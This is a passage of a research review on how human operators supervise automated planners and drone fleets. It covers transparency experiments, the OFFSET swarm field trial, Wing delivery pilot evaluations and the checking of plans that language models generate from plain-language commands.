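People who don't look carefully at automatic explanations might pay more attention to ones they ask for. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, using two experiments with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Each participant did 50 missions with the plainer display, 50 with the fuller one and 50 in which they could choose between them, so the aid gave ten wrong plans in each condition.

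In the first experiment, 73 students looked at the map for six seconds before each mission, without the vehicles' scores or the advice, and rated how hard the mission would be. They then had up to 24 seconds to decide. When they could choose, they picked the fuller display for only 39% of missions, although there was no penalty for doing so. Twelve people never picked it and four always did. They chose it for missions they expected to be harder, rating these 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the rest.

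Letting people choose between the displays did not make them more accurate than assigning them either one, and it raised workload. The fuller display did not make people better at telling right plans from wrong ones in this experiment either (d′ was no higher). People accepted 88% of right plans with the plainer display and 92% with the fuller one, and bias went from −0.30 to −0.48. Transparency seems mainly to have made people readier to agree. They also rejected somewhat fewer wrong plans with the fuller display, but that difference was not significant.

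The researchers suspected that the preview had weakened the benefit of the fuller display, or that mixing the two displays from one mission to the next had prevented people from developing a routine. In the second experiment, they removed the preview and kept each display in its own block. Eighty-eight students took part and had 30 seconds per mission. When the students could choose, they started with the plainer display and could open the fuller one with a button. They opened it on 43% of missions; 21 people never did, and 12 always did.

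With the fuller display, people again accepted more correct plans and decided faster, but their rate of rejecting wrong plans did not change. The differences in d′ just missed significance (p = 0.07). Participants who could choose their display were no more accurate than those given a fixed one. By the third block, though, participants with the fuller display judged plans clearly better than those with the plainer one. Participants were still learning the task, and the researchers say experts might use the choice differently. In unpublished data, the researchers found that people who were better at controlling their attention benefited more from the fuller display.

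Participants chose to open the explanation on harder missions, where mistakes were more likely anyway, so accuracy on missions with and without it isn't comparable. The data therefore do not show that they opened it too seldom. Another group had found that people who could request explanations did so on 68% of missions, and decided faster than people who had to step through them all, and just as accurately.

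In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, which used the same vehicle task, researchers told some participants to take their time and check the display when their trust was inappropriate. This feedback didn't make them more accurate either, but a fuller display improved participants' decisions.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues then pooled six of the group's experiments that compared plainer and fuller displays, giving more weight to the more precise results. On average, the fuller display raised correct acceptance, d′, trust and usability ratings, reduced decision time and workload, and made people more inclined to accept. It did not raise correct rejection. The pooled result is more reliable than any one experiment, since two of the six found no significant effect on d′. But all six came from one laboratory and used similar students and the same task, so the pooled result cannot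 show whether the pattern would hold elsewhere.

### Time pressure, decision risk and a second task

People with too little time to check the advice may need the explanation most, or may not have time to read it. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the advice. In the group's other 2024 experiment, people with a 25-second limit took 11 or 12 seconds on average, so a 12-second limit would cut short many ordinary decisions.

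Participants caught fewer of the aid's errors when they had less time. The fuller display improved d′ without increasing workload, again mostly because people accepted more correct plans, but it did not offset the harm from time pressure. Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) similarly found that transparency improved people's use of the advice but did not offset the harm from doing another, unautomated task at the same time. Both results matter for supervising several vehicles, where someone deciding about one plan usually has others waiting.

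In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), mistakes on high-risk missions cost participants more money. Participants could check the Recommender's advice with a calculator, but each check also reduced their pay. On high-risk missions, they checked more often, were more likely to reject wrong advice, and reported higher workload. Raising the stakes had more effect on how participants responded to wrong advice than explaining the advice did.

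The fuller display in that experiment did not make decisions more accurate, but people used the calculator less often and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. This is the group's most direct evidence that people can rely on an explanation instead of checking. Using the calculator less may have been reasonable, because people could see the sums on the screen, and the published summary does not report that their accuracy fell.

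Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues used the same financial method in their first experiment and found no effect of risk on accuracy or on how often people chose the fuller explanation. They told participants that wrong choices on high-risk missions would reduce their bonus most, so they doubt that people failed to notice the stakes. Each person saw only about 15 wrong plans at each risk level, which would make a modest effect hard to detect. The benefit of higher stakes is therefore less certain than the 2023 result suggests. Students risking part of a bonus are also a weak model of an officer who could lose a vehicle or kill someone.

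### Reviews and contrary results

Research outside this laboratory also generally favours transparency, but the results vary with the operator's task. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, screened 1,575 papers published since 2000 and found 17 suitable experiments. In six of these, people responded to proposals, as in the Australian task. In five they supervised automation and intervened when necessary, and in six they only watched. The reviewers found promising effects on performance and situation awareness when people responded to proposals or supervised automation, generally without more workload.

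They also found reasons for caution. Twelve of the 17 experiments used non-experts, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Only nine measured situation awareness, and the results were mixed and depended partly on the method. In one experiment, situation awareness improved when measured by questions asked while the simulation was frozen, but not when participants rated their own. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft acknowledge that they did not measure situation awareness, so their results show that people made better choices but not that they understood more about the mission.

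The Australian researchers cite a 2023 meta-analysis of transparency research by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, along with the narrative reviews, for the conclusion that transparency can make people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or increasing workload. Accuracy is usually averaged over right and wrong advice, so it can rise even when people miss wrong advice as often as before, as happened in the pooled Australian results.

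Some experiments have found that transparency made people's decisions worse. Bhaskara and colleagues had people manage several vehicles in a 2021 experiment. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's summary, more transparency increased automation bias, lowered correct rejection and reduced d′, which means people became worse at telling right advice from wrong as well as readier to accept it. The contrast with the group's later results suggests that the design of the explanation matters. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the faster decisions in their own experiments to icons and bars, where other researchers had often used text.

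The kind of automation also matters. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear power plant operators. When displays showed the automation's activity next to each piece of equipment, operators responded faster to problems and found the work less complex. In another experiment, software ran the start-up of the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities. These displays did not help operators deal with problems, and they noticed fewer deviations in the plant and did less checking of their own.

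*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) reports a similar lack of benefit in a task where the situation kept changing while people were deciding. Transparency made no significant difference to any measure of performance. People did better with an aid than without one, but worse than the aid did alone. When the researchers withdrew the aid, participants showed little sign of having learned to do the task themselves.

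In the Australian vehicle task, nothing moves and participants are prompted for a decision on every mission, so they never have to notice for themselves that a plan needs checking. Operators supervising vehicles already under way must notice this on their own, and the waiting times in MIT's MAUVE experiments suggest that busy operators often fail to.

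## Field trials with swarms and drone fleets

In trials with real fleets, batteries run out, radio links fail and wind brings drones down, so a supervisor has more reasons to intervene than in the laboratory and is less sure what has gone wrong. These trials also involve far more vehicles than laboratory studies. Researchers have used them mainly to measure the supervisor's workload, and much less to test whether the supervisor notices a bad plan.

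### A swarm in a mock town

The OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns at Army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines one team at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The two people who took turns as swarm commander had both helped to develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week.

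The robots searched for coded tags that stood for intelligence, explosives, hostile people or a high-value target. Some tags could disable a robot until a medic revived it. The commander worked indoors, out of sight of the swarm, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town.

The team wrote a mission plan in advance, and the commander released each phase by triggering a signal on the model. The commander could also choose a tactic from a menu, such as surveying the outside of a building. The commander could assign particular vehicles or a group to each tactic, or leave the choice to a program called the dispatcher, which picked suitable vehicles close to the target. The vehicles then planned their own routes. Adams's university, Oregon State, compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. IMPACT's plays worked similarly, but its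 operators approved the choice of vehicle, whereas the swarm commander could start a tactic without reviewing the dispatcher's choice.

### Estimating workload in the field

The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table recorded noise. Neural networks used these readings to estimate the commander's cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload every five seconds. The researchers then added typical values for anything they could not measure and rescaled the total:

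workload = 100 × (measured components + values for missing components) / 70.4

The divisor was the highest total in a workload model from an earlier experiment. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

The workload scores are rough. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker under the headset, so they treated visual workload as a constant, and the score could not rise when a commander had more to look at. One commander said that vision contributed most to their workload. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values drawn around the average. Stress probably pushed some scores too high, because it raises heart rate and breathing. The networks also came from a laboratory task in which one person supervised a single aircraft.

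Of the 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, which is about half an hour in 17 hours. None were in the underload range. The published figure of 3.19% is the ratio of overload scores to normal scores.

| Period | Vehicles available | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, with visitors watching (35 minutes) | 91 real | 16.2% |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | 91 real, 30 simulated | 4.7% |
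| 17 November, midday shift | 30 to 125 simulated, then 81 real and 30 simulated | 6.1% |
| All shifts | Varied | 3.1% |

The number of vehicles does not explain the peaks well. On 16 November, the commander wanted to keep as many drones as possible in the air for the visitors. Many drones blocked one another over the launch area. Commanders usually let the vehicles resolve such conflicts themselves, but this one intervened early and issued many extra tactics.

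The longest continuous overload lasted four and a quarter minutes. It happened the next day, while the commander was struggling with a failing mobile network and after the team had switched to only 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks, and workload stayed mostly in the normal range.

That shift also shows how a supervisor can lose the information needed to intervene. The team launched a plan with real drones in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, but the commander's display was not receiving the drones' positions. Drones of one model began falling out of the sky. Colleagues urged the commander to recall the drones, but the commander could not do so until restoring the data link several minutes into the flight.

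The researchers also asked commanders to rate their own workload about every ten minutes. These ratings averaged 33 out of 100, compared with about 47 for the sensor-based scores. Periodic ratings can also miss periods of overload: during one on 17 November, the researchers could not collect the planned rating because the commander was too distracted.

Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions despite these episodes, and answer the question in their title with "Yes!". That answer needs qualifying, because the figure of 100 counts the different vehicles used during a shift, and many of the drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes. On 16 November, the commander used 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes and 103 vehicles, including simulated ones, later in the shift. In the exercise's largest deployment, two commanders divided the town between them.

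Other people also swapped batteries, watched for safety, ran the dispatcher's computer and relayed messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a second OFFSET swarm, which had a separate commander and operator. The commander did not directly command the swarm, and the operator turned the mission plan into tactics. A "swarm health engineer" monitored the network and could be asked to investigate errors, so the operator was not solely responsible for diagnosing faulty vehicles.

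### A planner that mixed real and simulated drones

The clearest planner error at Fort Campbell involved the dispatcher. Real and simulated vehicles appeared on the same map, and the software handled both identically. This was useful for training, but the dispatcher could answer a request meant for simulated drones by launching real ones, which could injure anyone in the launch area.

One commander said in a debriefing that the team discovered this during an early mixed shift. After that, the commander sometimes had to select simulated drones one at a time from the launch area. Pointing at a drone brought up a summary, which marked simulated drones with a dashed grey box. The commander had to check for the box on every selection, knowing that a mistake could endanger the crew, and reported feeling "red lined".

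Refusing the dispatcher's help was reasonable because it could not make a distinction needed for safety. But the dispatcher also allowed one person to command so many vehicles, and working without it brought back much of the workload it had removed. Both commanders said that selecting simulated vehicles by hand was stressful when real ones might also respond.

On 17 November, the other commander used a check that took less effort. Before launching a plan, the commander asked colleagues to confirm that it would not send up the real drones in the launch area. The colleagues could tell real drones from simulated ones, which the dispatcher could not. The study measured workload but not reliance, so it does not show how many wrong allocations the dispatcher made or what share the commanders stopped.

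### Research for the US aviation regulator

US rules for small commercial drones prohibit one person from operating several at once. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned research on what it would need to know before relaxing the ban. The result was *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) by ASSURE, a university research alliance that the FAA supports.

ASSURE reviewed about 100 papers and found no field study in which drones flew missions like those companies were planning. Most of the experiments used simulations without realistic flight dynamics, and few measured safety outcomes such as collisions or lost aircraft. Participants generally had no drone pilot's certificate or other aviation experience.

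The researchers then analysed two jobs. In one, a supervisor oversaw up to 100 identical delivery drones, each making its own deliveries. In the other, a supervisor oversaw up to 11 drones of different types that worked together to light controlled fires along a ridge. For the delivery job, the researchers described 38 unexpected events and ten distractions.

However, they tested these jobs with computer models of a supervisor. The original plan included a simulation with human participants, but a September 2021 revision removed it and expanded the modelling. The project can therefore suggest which events are worth testing, but not how quickly or reliably real pilots would respond to them.

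### Wing's pilots and a change in the weather

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) studied certified pilots at Wing, a drone delivery company. The pilots used Wing's delivery interface and simulator at one of its training facilities. Seven took part, and the researchers analysed data from six.

Software assigned the orders and flew the deliveries, and these pilots mainly decided whether to pause takeoffs. They were supposed to do so if the weather became unsuitable, or if a crewed aircraft was too low and was inside or heading into a central zone on the traffic display. The pilots could normally also order drones to land immediately, but the researchers left this out of the evaluation.

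Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions. The first had either 10 or 24 launch sites, called nests, and about 30 drones in the air. The second had 24 nests and many more drones.

| Condition | Pilots | Average drones in flight | Estimated workload (0–100) | Self-rated workload | Situation awareness questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nests, few drones | 3 | 27 | 29 | 24 | 93% |
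| 24 nests, few drones | 3 | 31 | 29 | 21 | 93% |
| 24 nests, many drones | 6 | 76 | 29 | 18 | 96% |

Estimated workload never approached the overload threshold of 60. This contradicted the researchers' own model, which had predicted overload in every condition. The model represented the work of monitoring *n* drones as

*w* = *a*(1 + 0.5 ln *n*)

where *a* is the workload of monitoring one. The logarithm means that each extra drone adds less work than the one before. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises *w* by about 17%, whereas a model that added the same amount for every drone would multiply it by about 2.5. Even the slower increase did not appear in the pilots' overall workload.

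The usual fan-out formula also fits this job poorly because it assumes that each vehicle regularly needs the operator's attention. Wing's pilots directed about half their glances at the display of crewed air traffic, which does not increase with the number of drones.

The study by Adams, Sanchez and colleagues is too small and too limited in design to "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance, as they say it does. Every pilot did the session with many drones second, so practice could have hidden an effect of the larger fleet. The researchers also chose conditions that they expected to have little effect. In the segment with two crewed aircraft, workload rose slightly but reliably with more drones. The safest conclusion is that a larger fleet adds little work as long as the drones need no help.

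### How quickly and reliably the pilots responded

Each session included three unexpected events: one crewed aircraft approaching, then two at about the same time, then bad weather. The researchers designed the events so that the pilot had to watch the crewed aircraft but needed to pause only for the weather.

A change in a coded line of text signaled bad weather. In one version of the report, the wind entry went from "16012KT" to "17022KT", an increase from 12 knots to 22. Most of the pilots knew roughly when to expect a new report, but they often took some time to notice it. Only about 3% of the pilots' glances during the sessions went to the weather window.

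The evaluation does not report how long pilots took to respond to events, but the situation awareness questions give a rough indication. A little over two minutes after the weather changed, the pilots were asked whether they expected to change the system's status soon. The answer counted as correct only if the pilot had already paused the system and expected no further change. In the first session, four of the six pilots got this wrong, and three of them were still wrong on a similar question more than five minutes after the change. In the second session, with many more drones in the air, the pilots did much better, probably because they had learned to watch for the weather.

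Together, the six pilots answered only five of the 12 weather questions correctly in their first session. Overall scores still exceeded 92% because nothing needed to change in the other five segments, where a pilot could have answered every such question correctly by saying "no" without looking at the screen. One pilot failed to identify an approaching aircraft in the two-aircraft segment of both sessions, though it was on the display each time.

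In each of these events, the software assigned and flew the deliveries correctly, and the pilot had to notice something outside the plan that made it unsafe. The withdrawn targets in MIT's MAUVE simulator were similar, because new information made the existing plan wrong. The delivery events suggest that a pilot with low workload and a good record on routine questions can still take several minutes to notice a rare change.

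The seventh pilot's session came closest to a test of faulty automation. The researchers had set the simulator incorrectly, and the pilot kept the system paused for most of the session. Given their aims, the researchers reasonably excluded the data, but a similar session would be informative in a study of whether pilots notice when the software is wrong.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator

The US military now wants software that lets one operator control many kinds of vehicle. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, joined with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to open a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. Jamison (2026), in *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator*, reports prizes of up to $100 million for a system that turns a commander's intent, given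 by voice, text or touch, into coordinated action by vehicles on land, at sea or in the air.

The competition proceeds in rounds of increasing difficulty, and companies that fail a round drop out. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators test each entry live and consider whether it reduces operators' workload and can work with different vehicles. The best performers can go straight to contracts for large-scale use. The Pentagon plans to publish results after the competition ends, so there are no public figures yet on how often operators catch the software's errors.

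Reducing workload is a sensible goal, but measuring workload is a poor substitute for those figures. An operator's workload can be low because the software explains its plans well or because the operator accepts them unchecked, as the obedient operator in MIT's OPS-USERS experiment did. A fair comparison of the companies' systems would have to include some wrong plans and count how many each system's operators stopped.

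### Checking a plan generated from a sentence

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when the competition opened, wanted commanders to direct vehicles "through plain language" by stating the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want. The Defense Innovation Unit expects such commands to replace menus and programming. Large language models are an obvious way to build this interface because they can turn ordinary sentences into structured instructions or code.

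The OFFSET commander picked a tactic from a fixed menu, so the request was rarely ambiguous, and errors arose in the choice of vehicles or in the flight. When a plan begins as a sentence, software first has to translate the sentence into tasks and constraints, then allocate vehicles and plan routes. Either step can go wrong. The operator has to check the translation as well as the plan, because a plan based on a mistranslated request may look no different on the map from a correct one.

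Suppose an operator types, "Keep two boats at the harbour mouth until the convoy has passed, and stay north of the breakwater." The software turns "until the convoy has passed" into "until 14:00", when the convoy is due. Two suitable boats take up the right positions by legal routes, but if the convoy is an hour late, they leave before it arrives. The operator could have caught the error by checking the end time in the task's settings, but not by checking the boats' routes.

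Suppose that the software mistranslates five of 100 requests and makes a poor plan for another five. An operator who catches bad plans as well as participants did with IMPACT's fullest display, where they correctly rejected 81%, would stop about four of the five poor plans. If the same operator never checks the translations, all five mistranslations get through, and the overall rate of correct rejection is only about 40%.

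The software's explanation may not help the operator catch a mistranslation. It could correctly explain that it chose those boats because they could stay until 14:00. If a language model writes both the plan and the explanation, the explanation might also repeat the operator's original words, "until the convoy has passed", while the vehicles follow the fixed time. Displaying the actual constraints that the vehicles will follow is therefore a stronger check than asking the software to describe its plan in fluent English.

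An operator who has just written a request knows what it was supposed to mean, which is an advantage over participants in the IMPACT experiments, who had to connect a plan with messages from other people. If the screen lists the constraints before any routes appear, comparing them with the intended meaning should be fairly easy, at least while the operator has time and remembers the request. The advantage shrinks when several requests are waiting or when someone else wrote the order.

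Requests in ordinary language also leave out details. An operator who asks for "a look at the north gate" may not have decided how long the look should last or whether a noisy drone is acceptable. The software has to make those choices, and the operator may accept them as though they had been part of the request. Researchers who test such planners with people will need to decide in advance what each request requires, because otherwise they cannot tell which of the operators' acceptances were misuse.
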